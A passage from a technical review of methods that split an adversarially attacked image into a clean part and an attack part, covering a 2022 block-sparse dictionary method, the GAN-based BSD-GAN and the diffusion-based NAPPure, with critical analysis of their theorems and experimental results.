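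This part of the argument is sound, but the conclusion needs more than the one training image of the same class that Thaker and colleagues require in the region. One image supplies one gradient, whose multiples form a line. With two classes, one gradient is enough, because v always points in the same direction for images with the same label. With ten classes, v depends on how the network divides its probability among the nine wrong answers, so up to nine training images with sufficiently different gradients may be necessary.

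### Do images share regions?

The requirement that a training image lie in the same region is much harder to meet, because even a small network can divide image space into many regions. *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* (2019) found about 40,000 regions in a single two-dimensional slice of the input space of a network with only 192 ReLU units.

Thaker and colleagues cite two papers to support this step, but the measurements in both are evidence against it for ordinary networks. One is *Towards Robust, Locally Linear Deep Networks* (Lee, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, 2019), which they cite for the claim that training can produce large regions. When Lee and colleagues trained a four-layer network on MNIST in the ordinary way, the 10,000 test images fell into 10,000 different regions. The median ℓ2 distance from an image to the nearest boundary of its region was 0.0006.

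They then added a training penalty that enlarges the regions. Accuracy stayed at 98%, and the 10,000 images still occupied 9,986 regions. A stronger penalty reduced the number of occupied regions to 8,523 and raised the median distance to about 0.03, but lowered accuracy by one percentage point. In that network, some regions contained similar-looking images of different digits, such as a 1 and a 7. Enlarging the regions enough for images to share them can therefore undermine the assumption that images in a region belong to the same class. A training image of another class would still provide a gradient from the right subspace, but the corresponding attack would be in the wrong block of the dictionary.

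The other citation, for the assumption that images in a region share a class, is to *Locally Linear Attributes of ReLU Neural Networks* (Sattelberg, Cavalieri and colleagues, 2020). Sattelberg and colleagues found that even for simple networks on MNIST, fewer than 1% of images shared a region with another image. If a test image is alone in its region, the four steps don't show anything about its attack.

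### Similar gradients in different regions

Block sparsity could still hold approximately if the gradients in different regions are similar. Sattelberg and colleagues tested a similar idea. For each class score, they clustered the affine functions that the network uses at the training images. They then classified each test image using only the average function of the nearest cluster. The table gives the percentage of MNIST test images that each network classified correctly.

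| Network | Original | 1 function per class | 10 per class | 1,000 per class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer of 128 units | 96.0 | 86.8 | 92.3 | 95.1 |
| Small convolutional network | 98.1 | 67.7 | 86.4 | 95.9 |
| Inception-v3 | 99.1 | 9.7 | 96.6 | 97.0 |
| ResNet-152 | 98.9 | 14.3 | 81.7 | 89.8 |

The simplest network behaves almost like one affine function, so its gradients at different images must be fairly similar. The deep ResNet needs far more functions, and even 10,000 per class give only 93.8% accuracy on clean images. But this accuracy is an indirect measure, because an averaged function can classify digits well and still lose the fine pixel patterns that an attack exploits.

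*Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016) gives more direct evidence of shared attack directions. It collected the normal vectors to a network's decision boundary near many natural images. Near each image, the normal is roughly the direction in which the smallest change alters the label. The singular values of the matrix of normals fell off quickly, unlike those of a matrix of random directions, so most of the normals lie close to a subspace with far fewer dimensions than the image has pixels. *Origins of Low-dimensional Adversarial Perturbations* (2022) explains theoretically why the leading directions of a set of gradients contain perturbations that fool the classifier on many images.

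Both results make an attack dictionary more plausible, but neither establishes the properties it requires. A subspace can contain a perturbation that fools the classifier on a given image without containing the δ that the attacker computed. The subspace is also common to images of all classes, while block sparsity requires attacks on different classes to use different columns.

### From gradients to attacks

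Even if the gradient at a test image is an exact combination of training gradients, the attack on that image need not be a combination of training attacks. The next table shows this for two training images, A and B, and a new image whose gradient is halfway between theirs. The budget is 1 in each norm.

| | Image A | Image B | New image | Is the new vector a combination of A's and B's? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
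| Gradient | (2, 3, 1) | (2, −1, −3) | (2, 1, −1) | Yes |
| ℓ2 attack | (0.53, 0.80, 0.27) | (0.53, −0.27, −0.80) | (0.82, 0.41, −0.41) | Yes |
| ℓ∞ attack | (1, 1, 1) | (1, −1, −1) | (1, 1, −1) | No |
| ℓ1 attack | (0, 1, 0) | (0, 0, −1) | (1, 0, 0) | No |

The one-step ℓ2 attack only rescales the gradient, so it stays in the same subspace. The new ℓ∞ attack isn't a combination of A's and B's, because its second and third entries differ and any such combination would make them equal. The ℓ1 attack alters a different pixel in each of the three images. The proof in the 2022 paper concerns gradients, so it covers only the one-step ℓ2 attack. With two classes the problem doesn't arise, because all images in a region with the same label have gradients in the same direction and therefore the same attack in every norm.

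The attacks in the experiments also took many steps. For MNIST, the ℓ2 version of PGD took 200 steps of size 0.1 within a budget of 2. The step size is more than 150 times the median distance to a region boundary that Lee and colleagues measured. They used a different network, and a region can extend further in some directions than others, but the attack probably leaves its starting region at the first step. After that, it adds gradients from other regions, each with its own matrix P_S.

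Liu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Low Rank Adaptation for Adversarial Perturbation*, prove that each gradient in such an attack lies in a subspace of at most C dimensions, where C is the number of classes. This doesn't limit the finished perturbation much, because the subspace can change at each step. With ten classes and 100 steps, the combined limit is 1,000 dimensions, more than the 784 pixels in an MNIST image.

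Liu and colleagues also measured perturbations for several large networks, including a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer, and found them approximately low-rank. When they rebuilt perturbations from the largest 20% of singular values, the median ℓ2 size needed for a successful attack rose only from 2.27 to 2.44. But they treated each perturbation as a matrix with the shape of the image, so low rank means that a few row and column patterns make up a single perturbation. Two low-rank perturbations can share no patterns, in which case a dictionary built from one does not help represent the other.

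### Convolutional and very deep networks

The affine argument still holds for convolution, which is linear, and for max pooling, which keeps the largest value in a small neighbourhood and is affine as long as the same value stays largest. Sattelberg and colleagues treat Inception-v3 and ResNet-152 as piecewise linear. In 2023, however, Thaker and colleagues wrote that their earlier paper's results support the attack dictionary only for fully connected networks that are locally linear. They suggested that this was why identifying the attack type worked poorly with a large convolutional network on CIFAR-10.

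That seems too strict as a statement about affine regions, but it may well be right in practice. More layers usually mean more regions, and the cluster results suggest that gradients vary more between images in a ResNet than in a shallow network. Networks with smooth activations, such as the GELU units common in transformers, have no exactly affine regions, so their dictionary would have to rely on approximate similarity.

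### The convex program

The 2022 method models the clean image with a dictionary too. The columns of D_s are training images, scaled to length 1 and grouped in one block per class, and c_s holds their weights. The method favours few blocks in both dictionaries:

minimise ‖c_s‖₁,₂ + ‖c_a‖₁,₂ subject to x' = D_s c_s + D_a c_a

This problem is convex, so unlike GAN inversion it has no poor local minima. Real images rarely satisfy the equation with only a few blocks, and the version used in the experiments allows a mismatch:

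minimise ½‖x' − D_s c_s − D_a c_a‖² + λ_s‖c_s‖₁,₂ + λ_a‖c_a‖₁,₂

Solving this with thousands of columns for every suspect image would be slow. An active-set method works with a short list of blocks and adds to it when necessary. It relies on the same thresholding rule as the patch example. If o is the part of the image that the current fit leaves unexplained, an attack block D_a[i][j] keeps zero weight as long as

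‖D_a[i][j]ᵀo‖₂ ≤ λ_a

and the same rule with λ_s holds for the image blocks. Only blocks that correlate strongly with o can improve the fit. The algorithm proceeds as follows:

1. Start with no blocks, so that o is the suspect image itself.
2. Compute the correlation of every block with o, and set λ_s and λ_a to a fixed fraction of the highest value in each dictionary.
3. Add the image block and the attack block with the highest values to the list.
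4. Solve the convex problem using only the blocks on the list, and recompute o.
5. Repeat from the second step until the list stops growing.

The fraction in the second step must be below 1, because setting λ_s and λ_a to their highest values would make all the weights zero. The first round always adds an attack block, even if the image is clean.

The method then chooses the class whose image block, together with the whole estimated attack component, leaves the smallest error. Next, among the attack blocks for that class, it chooses the attack type that leaves the smallest error. The convex program contains no term that makes the image block and the attack block agree on the class. If the method gets the class wrong, it also looks for the attack type among attacks on the wrong class.

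### When the program finds the right blocks

Thaker and colleagues prove a condition under which the exact version of the program finds the right image block and the right attack block. Let D⁺ contain the columns of these two blocks and D⁻ all the other columns, and suppose that every block has m columns of length 1. For a vector v of length 1, the quantity

‖D[i]ᵀv‖₂/√m

measures how close v is to block i. It is the root mean square of the cosines between v and the columns of the block. The angular distance θ(v, D) is the angle whose cosine is the highest such value among the blocks of D. The covering radius γ(D⁺) is the largest value of θ(v, D⁺) for any v in the span of D⁺, so it is small if the right columns are spread evenly over the space they span. The program finds the right blocks if

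γ(D⁺) < θ(v, D⁻) for every v in the span of D⁺

Every direction in the span of the right blocks must be closer to those blocks than any direction in that span is to a wrong block.

Suppose each block has one column, the right image column is (1, 0, 0), and the right attack column is (0, 1, 0). These two columns span a plane, and the direction in it that they cover worst lies halfway between them, at 45° to each. Every wrong column must therefore make an angle of more than 45° with the plane. The column (0, 0, 1) satisfies this, but a column that rises only 30° from the plane doesn't.

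The condition becomes severe for large blocks. If the two right blocks together span ρ dimensions, choose ρ perpendicular directions in their span. For each block, the squares of its closeness to these directions add up to exactly 1. The total for both blocks is 2, so for at least one direction neither square exceeds 2/ρ, which means that

cos γ(D⁺) ≤ √(2/ρ)

Even without the attacks, 200 different digit images might reach ρ = 200. The cosine is then at most 0.1 and the covering radius at least 84°, so the columns of every wrong block must be nearly perpendicular to everything in the right span. Pictures of a 4 and a 9 overlap in many of their inked pixels, and their cosines are normally far above 0.1, so the MNIST dictionary almost certainly fails the condition.

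A second theorem in the paper weakens the condition by requiring the comparison of angles to hold only for a small set of special directions. Both conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so the method can work when they fail. The guarantees also assume that the clean image and the attack lie exactly in the spans of their blocks. They apply to the program with the exact equation, not to the version with a mismatch or to the active-set method. The paper doesn't evaluate either condition on real data.

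### Faces and digits

The experiments used MNIST and Extended Yale B, a set of 38 people's faces chosen because it suits a linear dictionary. The face classifier was a fully connected ReLU network with 96.3% accuracy on clean images. The MNIST classifier was a convolutional network with four convolutional and three fully connected layers. Test images from both datasets were attacked with PGD in each of the three norms, and the split was run with and without the attack dictionary.

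The table shows the percentage of attacked images for which each method found the right person or digit. The last column shows the percentage for which the split found the right norm. The last four rows cover attacks that were not used to build the dictionary.

| Attack | Network alone | Split without attack dictionary | Split with attack dictionary | Attack typing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yale B, ℓ∞ PGD | 15.1 | 79 | 97 | 52 |
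| Yale B, ℓ2 PGD | 4.2 | 51 | 96 | 76 |
| Yale B, ℓ1 PGD | 53.7 | 81 | 96 | 39 |
| **Yale B, average** | 24.3 | 70.3 | 96.3 | 55.7 |
| MNIST, ℓ∞ PGD | 0.03 | 54 | 77.3 | 73.2 |
| MNIST, ℓ2 PGD | 44.1 | 76 | 85.3 | 46 |
| MNIST, ℓ1 PGD | 42.0 | 75 | 86.0 | 36.6 |
| **MNIST, average** | 28.7 | 68.3 | 82.8 | 51.9 |
| MNIST, ℓ∞ momentum method | 0.02 | 59.5 | 74.3 | 79.0 |
| MNIST, ℓ2 Carlini–Wagner | 0 | 89.1 | 87.1 | 60.4 |
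| MNIST, ℓ2 decoupled direction and norm | 0 | 88.8 | 87.2 | 57.8 |
| **MNIST, average of these three** | 0 | 79.1 | 82.9 | 65.7 |

Adding the attack dictionary helped against every PGD attack, by 26 percentage points on average for faces and 14.5 for digits. The largest gain was against the ℓ2 attack on faces, from 51% to 96%. The paper is inconsistent about the budget of the ℓ∞ attack on faces, giving 0.02 in the results and 0.1 in the appendix.

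The gain was even larger when the original network classified the clean estimate of a face. Without the attack dictionary, the network's accuracy was 2.3%, no better than guessing among 38 people. The image columns probably then have to fit the perturbation as well, which distorts the clean estimate.

The comparison is between a dictionary of attacks and no extra term, so it doesn't show that the columns have to be attacks. Some other flexible term might also have absorbed the perturbation and improved the clean estimate. A dictionary of random patterns, or of attacks on an unrelated network, would have been a useful control. The paper reports only accuracies, but it would also help to know how much of a new attack's squared length the right block can reproduce, compared with the roughly one quarter expected for a random direction in 784 dimensions.

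The split worked well as a defence against a mixture of attacks but less well against a single known one. On MNIST it averaged 82.8% accuracy, compared with 67.8% for the strongest network trained against all three norms together and 73.6% for a network trained only against ℓ∞ attacks. Against ℓ∞ attacks alone, however, the ℓ∞-trained network reached 90.3% and the split 77.3%. The split also classified only 94% of clean digits correctly, compared with 99% for the undefended network. Passing the clean estimate back to the network avoided this loss.

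### Attack typing in 2022

The averages for both datasets are above the 33.3% expected from guessing, so the blocks carry some information about the norm. Attack typing is far from reliable, though, and results vary a lot between norms. Accuracy on ℓ1 attacks was barely above chance on both datasets. The 2023 paper reports that ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks are hard to tell apart, and that other researchers found the same.

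The pattern also fits the theory poorly. The theory covers one-step ℓ2 attacks best, but on MNIST the method recognised only 46% of ℓ2 attacks, compared with 73.2% of ℓ∞ attacks. On Yale B it recognised ℓ2 attacks more often than ℓ∞ attacks. Results for single norms can also be misleading, since a method that labelled every attack "ℓ∞" would score 100% on ℓ∞ attacks and zero on the others.

On MNIST, with the dictionary fixed, increasing the attack budget made the attack's type easier to identify but the digit harder to recognize. Faint attacks, which do little damage to the image, are therefore the hardest to assign to a type.

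### Attacks missing from the dictionary

The three additional attacks tested whether PGD columns can represent perturbations from other algorithms. The momentum method adds a running average of past gradients to each step. The Carlini–Wagner attack and the decoupled direction and norm attack look for a small perturbation that changes the label, rather than one that maximizes the loss within a budget. The method could still give a correct answer for all three, because each attack belongs to the ℓ∞ or ℓ2 family.

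The method found the right family in 65.7% of cases on average, more than for the PGD attacks in the dictionary. This is partly because the test contained no ℓ1 attacks, on which the method had been least accurate. Two of the three attacks were ℓ2, so always choosing ℓ2 would have scored 66.7%. The result is still better than that comparison suggests, because the method did well on both families, with 79% for the ℓ∞ attack and about 59% for the two ℓ2 attacks. PGD columns evidently capture something that other gradient-based attacks share.

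The attack dictionary was much less useful here for recognising the digit, raising the average by only 3.7 points. The whole gain came against the momentum method, which closely resembles PGD. Against the other two attacks, the split did slightly better without the dictionary. None of these tests involved a new kind of perturbation, such as a patch or a rotation, for which the dictionary has no correct block.

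### What followed

The 2022 results come from small grey images and small networks. A year later, Thaker and colleagues ran the same method on harder data, again with attacks in all three norms. It identified the class of 23.7% of attacked images on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small grey pictures of clothing, and 17% on CIFAR-10. Both datasets have ten classes, so guessing would give 10%.

Choi and colleagues include the 2022 method among those that rely on strong assumptions about how the attacker optimises the perturbation. Their own framework instead learns the structure of perturbations from observed attacks. Thaker and colleagues see the model of the clean image as the main problem, since photographs of a class do not generally lie near a linear subspace. Their 2023 method keeps the attack dictionary but replaces the dictionary of training images with a GAN.

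## A GAN as the model of clean images

BSD-GAN, a method that Thaker and colleagues published in 2023, drops the assumption that clean images of one class lie near a linear subspace.

### Where a linear dictionary fails

A linear dictionary assumes that rescaling and adding photographs of one class gives more photographs of that class. This is nearly true of a face under changing light, because the light from two lamps adds up. But adding two photographs of ships in different positions gives a double exposure rather than a realistic photograph of a ship.

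Suppose every clean image has five pixels, one bright and four black. A single number, the position of the bright pixel, describes each image. The five possible images are linearly independent, so a dictionary that contains all of them can reproduce any five-pixel image, including any attacked one. A smaller dictionary can't reproduce all the clean images. A generator that turns a position into an image can produce all five and very few other images.

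The same dilemma arises with real photographs. A block of 200 CIFAR-10 images spans at most 200 of the data's 3,072 dimensions, so it misses most of the detail in a new photograph. Adding columns captures more of that detail, but also more of the perturbation.

In 2022, Thaker and colleagues defended the dictionary by comparing it to manifold learning, which approximates a curved set of data piece by piece, using the nearest neighbours of each point. Their blocks are much coarser, because each holds all the stored images of one class and the penalty doesn't favour similar images within a block. The piece for the digit 4 is therefore the whole span of its 200 stored examples. They also suggested building the dictionary from learned features instead of pixels. That could make the set of clean data less curved, but after a nonlinear feature map the suspect image is generally no longer a sum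 of a clean part and an attack part.

### Plain inversion

*Defense-GAN* (Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa, 2018) had already used inversion without an attack component to purify attacked images. The method runs L steps of gradient descent from each of R random starting codes and keeps the best reconstruction. The paper mostly uses L = 200 and R = 10.

More steps improved accuracy on clean MNIST images. On images attacked with FGSM, accuracy rose at first but fell after a certain number of steps, because the reconstruction began to include parts of the perturbation. The short code alone therefore doesn't keep the attack out, and stopping early provides some of the protection. The number of restarts also had a very strong effect on accuracy, which Samangouei and colleagues attribute to the nonconvexity of the problem.

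Plain inversion also worked much better on digits than on clothing. In one test, the attacker computed FGSM perturbations on a substitute network. Raising the ℓ∞ budget from 0.1 to 0.3 lowered accuracy with Defense-GAN from 98.6% to 93.1% on MNIST, and from 88.4% to 51.3% on Fashion-MNIST. At a budget of 0.3, even people find the clothing images hard to classify.

### The joint algorithm

BSD-GAN starts from plain inversion and then lets the attack dictionary compete with the generator to explain the image. It minimises

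‖x' − G(z) − D_a c‖² + λ‖c‖₁,₂

over the code z and the attack weights c, while the generator's own weights and the dictionary stay fixed. The algorithm has these steps:

1. Invert x' as Defense-GAN does, to get a starting code z.
2. Compute the current error, e = G(z) + D_a c − x'.
3. Take a gradient step on the code: z ← z − η J(z)ᵀe. Here η is the step size, and the matrix J(z) contains the effect of each number in the code on each pixel.
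4. Take a gradient step on the attack weights, c − η D_aᵀe, and then shorten each block of the result by a fixed amount. Set any block that is too short for this to zero.
5. Repeat from the second step.
6. Give G(z) to the original classifier, which supplies the label.
7. Choose the attack block that, together with G(z), leaves the smallest error. Its norm is the predicted attack type.

The third step is ordinary backpropagation through the generator. The fourth is a proximal step, which handles a penalty that has no gradient at zero by solving a small optimization problem exactly. For this penalty, the solution is the same block thresholding that finds a patch in a window of pixels. In the pseudocode, both updates use the error from the previous round, so the order of the updates makes no difference, although Thaker and colleagues call the algorithm alternating.

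Unlike plain inversion, this method removes from the error e the part of the perturbation that the dictionary represents, so that part no longer shifts the code z towards the attacked image. The benefit depends on how well the stored attacks can represent a new one, since any part they cannot represent stays in e and still shifts z.

### The two convergence theorems

The generator makes the problem nonconvex, so gradient steps could stop at a poor solution. Thaker and colleagues prove two theorems that rule this out under certain assumptions.

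Their first theorem covers the problem without the penalty, λ = 0. It says that z and c together converge linearly to a pair (z*, c*) that explains the image perfectly. Linear convergence means that the distance to the solution shrinks by at least a fixed factor in each round. With a factor of 0.9, for example, 100 rounds reduce the distance to less than 0.003% of its original value. The theorem makes four assumptions:

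- **An exact split exists.** The input equals G(z*) + D_a c*, with nothing left over.
- **The activations are smooth.** The function that each unit applies must be twice differentiable. Sigmoid, softplus and GELU units qualify.
- **A local error bound holds.** At every point on the algorithm's path, the gradient must be at least μ times as long as the distance to (z*, c*), for some fixed μ > 0.
- **The step size lies in a certain range.** The range depends on μ and on the largest and most negative curvatures of the loss. Steps that are too long overshoot, and where the curvature is negative the proof also excludes very short ones.

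The gradient is zero at a local minimum, so a path that satisfies the error bound can't end at one unless it is the solution. However, the bound doesn't guarantee that a gradient step moves closer to the solution. Where the loss curves downwards, a step can increase the distance, so the theorem also requires μ to be large enough to outweigh the negative curvature.

The second theorem includes the penalty, so it is closer to the method Thaker and colleagues used on images. It replaces the error bound with a similar assumption, the proximal Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, which requires the possible improvement from the next step to be at least proportional to the gap between the current objective and its minimum. The conclusion is weaker than the first theorem's because it guarantees only that the value of the objective converges linearly to its minimum. If several splits achieve the minimum,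 the theorem doesn't determine which one the algorithm finds.

With no attack component, the analysis also gives linear convergence for plain GAN inversion.

### What the error bound assumes about the attack

The error bound constrains the generator and also requires the attack to be distinguishable from a change in the clean image. As an example, suppose the generator produces flat grey images, G(z) = z·(1, 1, 1, 1, 1), the dictionary has a single column of length 1, and the loss is half the squared error. For three different columns, the table shows the largest possible μ and the number of rounds that guarantees a thousandfold reduction in error with a step size of 1/6.

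| Attack column | μ | Rounds needed |
|---|---|---|
| (1, −1, 1, −1, 0)/2 | 1 | 38 |
| (1, 1, 1, 1, 0)/2 | 0.17 | 239 |
| (1, 1, 1, 1, 1)/√5 | 0 | no number is enough |

The first column is perpendicular to every change in brightness, so the algorithm separates the two parts quickly. The second brightens four of the five pixels, so it is easily confused with a brighter clean image. The third is a change in brightness, so raising z and lowering c can leave the image unchanged, and no amount of computation can then recover the true split.

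The penalty also does more harm when the two parts overlap. Suppose the clean image has brightness 2 and the attacker adds the second column with weight 1, giving x' = (2.5, 2.5, 2.5, 2.5, 2). Minimising half the squared error plus 0.1|c| gives c = 0.5 and z = 2.2, so the method finds only half the attack and its clean estimate is too bright. If the attacker uses the first column instead, the same penalty gives c = 0.9 and z = 2. The algorithm converges to the minimum in both cases, as the second theorem guarantees, but the minimum is a much better split with the first column.

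The first theorem is hard to apply to a real attack dictionary, which usually has enough columns to make the fit exact for any code z. Without a penalty, the loss is zero at every exact fit, so the algorithm stops at whichever one it reaches. The theorem guarantees convergence to the true split only by assuming that the algorithm's path satisfies an error bound around that split, which already rules out ending at any other. In practice, recovering the true split depends on the penalty, and the theorem that includes the penalty doesn't guarantee recovery.

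### Images outside the theorems

Neither theorem shows that the method recovers the clean part of a real photograph. The first requires an exact split, which the generator's error on a new photograph almost always rules out. Part of that error may also match columns of the attack dictionary and increase c. The second theorem can still show that the objective reaches its minimum, but not whether the estimated attack at that minimum is real.

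The smoothness assumption also excludes ReLU and leaky ReLU, whose slopes jump at zero. These are the usual activations in image GANs. DCGAN generators normally use ReLU, and the StyleGAN family uses leaky ReLU. The algorithm still runs on such networks because software assigns a slope at zero, but the first theorem doesn't apply to them.

### Checking the error bound

The error bound depends on the unknown solution z*, so nobody can check it on a suspect image. In a simulation, the experimenter chooses z* and can compare the length of the gradient with the distance to z* at every step. Thaker and colleagues did this for one-layer generators and found a positive μ, even when the weights were not random. These experiments supported the error bound, but the generators used leaky ReLU, which violates the theorem's smoothness assumption.

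One-layer generators are an easy case, however. For plain inversion with half the squared error as the loss, the bound can be proved by hand. Let G(z) = σ(Wz), where σ is a leaky ReLU with slope 1 for positive inputs and a smaller slope a for negative ones. Write Δ for z − z*. Each output then differs from its target by the corresponding entry of WΔ times some number between a and 1. Backpropagation multiplies this difference by a slope of a or 1, and then by Wᵀ. The gradient is therefore

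WᵀMWΔ

where M is a diagonal matrix whose entries are all at least a². Taking the inner product with Δ shows that the gradient is at least a²s² times as long as Δ, where s is the smallest singular value of W. So μ is positive whenever different codes always give different values of Wz, and the weights need not be random.

This argument fails with two layers because the first layer's slopes at the current code may differ from the slopes that relate its outputs to their targets. The product of matrices can then lose the property that keeps the gradient away from zero. The simulations are therefore weak evidence about deep generators, where local minima are a real concern. Thaker and colleagues give two other reasons to expect the bound to hold. They prove that it follows from conditions earlier papers placed on generators with random weights, and they point to the practical success of GAN inversion.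 They leave a proof for trained deep networks to future work.

### An earlier proof without random weights

Thaker and colleagues describe their analysis of GAN inversion as the first, to their knowledge, that does not assume random weights. That claim needs some qualification, because *Fast and Provable ADMM for Learning with Generative Priors* (Latorre Gómez, Eftekhari and Cevher, 2019) had already proved linear convergence to a neighbourhood of a solution without that assumption. Its algorithm treats the image w and the code z as separate variables, penalises the mismatch between w and G(z), and gradually brings the two into agreement. A heavier penalty can shrink the neighbourhood but slows the algorithm.

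Instead of an error bound along the path, they assume that the generator is smooth and nearly preserves distances. There must be fixed positive numbers p and q such that

p‖z − z'‖ ≤ ‖G(z) − G(z')‖ ≤ q‖z − z'‖

for any two codes. A generator that maps codes from 0 to 2π around a circle violates the lower limit, since codes near the two ends of the interval give almost the same image. Unlike an error bound that refers to an unknown solution, this condition concerns the generator alone.

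Latorre Gómez and colleagues prove that it holds for a broad class of networks, possibly after an arbitrarily small change to the weights. The codes must be bounded, the layers must not get narrower towards the output, and the activations must be smooth and strictly increasing. ReLU fails this last requirement too, but they report that generators with ELU, a smooth alternative, worked just as well. The result doesn't give the size of p, and when p is far smaller than q, the guaranteed rate of convergence is very slow.

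Their main theorem doesn't directly cover the split with an attack component either. Eliminating the attack component c leaves a convex loss that depends only on the clean estimate, so the problem fits their general form. But the theorem also requires this loss to be strongly convex, meaning it curves upwards by at least a fixed amount everywhere. Like the Huber loss, this loss stops curving once the attack component starts to absorb the error.

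### The experiments on real images

Thaker and colleagues used a different pretrained generator for each of three datasets. The MNIST generator was a DCGAN, an early convolutional design. The Fashion-MNIST generator was a Wasserstein GAN, which trains with a different measure of the distance between real and generated images and tends to be more stable. The CIFAR-10 generator was StyleGAN-XL, which is much larger and more recent. The attack dictionary again contained PGD perturbations in the three norms, computed on 200 training images per class.

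The table shows the percentage of attacked images that each method classified correctly, averaged over ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 attacks. For BSD-GAN, the original network classified the repaired image G(z).

| Dataset | Generator | Dictionary method of 2022 | BSD-GAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | DCGAN | 82.8 | 84.2 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Wasserstein GAN | 23.7 | 66.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | StyleGAN-XL | 17 | 78 |

On MNIST the GAN barely improved on the dictionary, and against ℓ∞ attacks the dictionary method did slightly better, with 77.3%. The GAN's higher average came from the other two norms, where it must have averaged more than 87%, compared with about 86% for the dictionary. Both methods did much better than the networks trained to resist attacks. Handwritten digits vary little, and 200 examples per class describe them fairly well, so a better model of clean images can help only a little.

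The gains on clothing and photographs are far too large to be due to chance. Since both versions model the attack in the same way, the gains support the view that the linear model of clean images was the main weakness of the 2022 method. But the methods also differ in other ways. A pretrained GAN has learned from a whole training set, whereas the dictionary in the 2022 experiments held only 200 images per class. BSD-GAN also takes its label from a trained neural network, while the dictionary method chooses the class whose stored images fit best. This labeling difference had almost no effect on MNIST, where passing the dictionary's clean estimate to the network gave 82.6% instead of 82.8%. It could matter more on CIFAR-10, where the best linear fit is a poor classifier even without an attack.

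The CIFAR-10 figure is also less precise than it looks, because the test used only 100 images. If the method's true accuracy were 78%, a test on 100 images would typically be off by about four percentage points in either direction. An error of that size hardly affects the comparison with 17%, but it would matter when comparing the method with another strong defence.

The experiments don't include plain Defense-GAN as a baseline, although BSD-GAN builds on it, so they don't show how much of the improvement comes from the attack dictionary and how much from the GAN alone. The results from Samangouei and colleagues can't replace this baseline because they used different generators, classifiers and attacks. A fair test would run the same inversion on the same images with c fixed at zero, much as the 2022 paper tested the dictionary method without its attack component.

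### Work since 2023

The paper dates from June 2023, before most of the current work on purification with diffusion models. *PurSAMERE* (2026), a more recent purification method, reached an average accuracy of 66.23% on CIFAR-10 against attacks in the same three norms. Its ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, about 0.031, is close to the 0.03 that Thaker and colleagues used. BSD-GAN's higher accuracy of 78% doesn't show that *PurSAMERE* is the weaker defence, because the attacks on *PurSAMERE* targeted the purification method itself, using approximate gradients, whereas those on BSD-GAN targeted only the classifier.

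The joint GAN method seems to have no published extension. Thaker's *Curriculum Vitae*, with entries up to 2024, lists the 2023 paper as submitted but not as accepted by a conference. The next listed work on images, from 2024, uses diffusion models to restore damaged images.

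## A diffusion denoiser as the model of clean images

A GAN can produce only some images, so any detail it cannot generate goes into the residual. A diffusion model gives every image some probability, so a method can compare whether an unusual clean image or an unusual attack is the more likely explanation of the input.

### The joint estimate in Bayesian form

*NAPPure* (Nan, Li and colleagues, 2025) starts by modeling the attacked image as x' = f(x, ε), where f is a type of perturbation, such as blurring. Here ε stands for the perturbation's parameters, such as the blur kernel, not the attacker's budget. For an ordinary additive attack, f(x, ε) = x + ε.

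If x and ε are independent, Bayes' rule gives the probability of a pair once the suspect image is known:

p(x, ε | x') = p(x) p(ε) p(x' | x, ε) / p(x')

The denominator is the same for every pair, so the most probable pair maximises

log p(x) + log p(ε) + log p(x' | x, ε)

The term log p(x) is higher when x looks like a clean image, log p(ε) is higher when ε is a plausible perturbation, and log p(x' | x, ε) is higher when x and ε together reproduce the suspect image x'. Treating x and ε as independent is a simplification, because an attacker computes ε from x.

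BSD-GAN maximises a sum of the same form. It treats all codes as equally likely and rules out every image that the generator can't make. Its block penalty corresponds to −log p(ε), and its squared error equals −log p(x' | x, ε) up to constants if the mismatch is Gaussian.

### Scoring an image by the denoiser's error

NAPPure replaces −log p(x) with a measure of how badly a denoiser restores x after someone adds noise to it:

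average of ‖D(x + σn; σ) − x‖²

where n is Gaussian noise and σ its strength. The denoiser moves images towards more probable ones, so it restores a typical clean image well and alters an unusual one. A suitably weighted average of this error over noise levels gives a lower bound on log p(x).

A Gaussian example shows what the score measures. Suppose that clean images vary along some direction with mean m and standard deviation s. For an image at position x along that direction, the ideal denoiser's average squared error is

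(σ²/(s² + σ²))² (x − m)² + a constant

With σ = 0.5, the factor in front of (x − m)² is 0.003 if s is 2, and 0.98 if s is 0.05. The penalty for moving an image along a direction in which clean images vary widely is therefore close to zero, and it is about 280 times as large for the same move along a direction in which they hardly vary.

The true log-probability would penalize the second move 1,600 times as heavily. Weighting each noise level by 1/σ³ and integrating over all levels would give the exact value here, (x − m)²/2s². NAPPure uses equal weights and draws σ between 0.4 and 0.6, which is simpler but makes rare and nearly impossible detail harder to tell apart. Reducing s from 0.05 to 0.005 should multiply the penalty by 100, but it barely changes the score.

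### NAPPure step by step

The full loss is

‖D(x + σn; σ) − x‖² + λ₁φ(ε) + λ₂‖x' − f(x, ε)‖²

where the penalty φ is smallest when the perturbation does nothing. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Set x to the suspect image and ε to a value that leaves images unchanged.
2. Draw a noise level σ and a noise pattern n, and add σn to x.
3. Denoise the result and measure its squared distance from x.
4. Add λ₂ times the mismatch between x' and f(x, ε), and take a gradient step on x to reduce the total.
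5. Take a gradient step on ε to reduce λ₁φ(ε) plus the same mismatch term.
6. Repeat from the second step, typically 500 times, and give x to the classifier.

For blur, ε is a small kernel, and φ is its squared distance from a kernel that has a 1 in the centre and zeros elsewhere. For distortion, ε is a field that shifts every pixel, and φ is its squared length. For occlusion, ε holds the pattern, position and size of a patch, and φ is the size. Position and size change in whole pixels and give no useful gradient, so Nan and colleagues train a small network to imitate f.

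### Results on traffic signs

Nan and colleagues tested the method on 512 images from GTSRB, a set of photographs of 43 types of traffic sign. They computed separate attacks against each defence, using knowledge of how it worked. The table gives the percentage of attacked images that the classifier labelled correctly. DiffPure and LM are purification methods that do not model the type of perturbation. The adversarially trained network was trained on the type of attack used against it.

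| Attack | No defence | Adversarial training | DiffPure | LM | NAPPure | NAPPure, type unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blur | 57.4 | 61.7 | 61.5 | 53.3 | 86.9 | 76.2 |
| Occlusion | 13.7 | 19.9 | 46.3 | 13.7 | 74.2 | 57.2 |
| Distortion | 1.6 | 19.7 | 21.9 | 8.8 | 51.4 | 37.4 |
| **Average of these three** | 24.2 | 33.8 | 43.2 | 25.3 | 70.8 | 56.9 |
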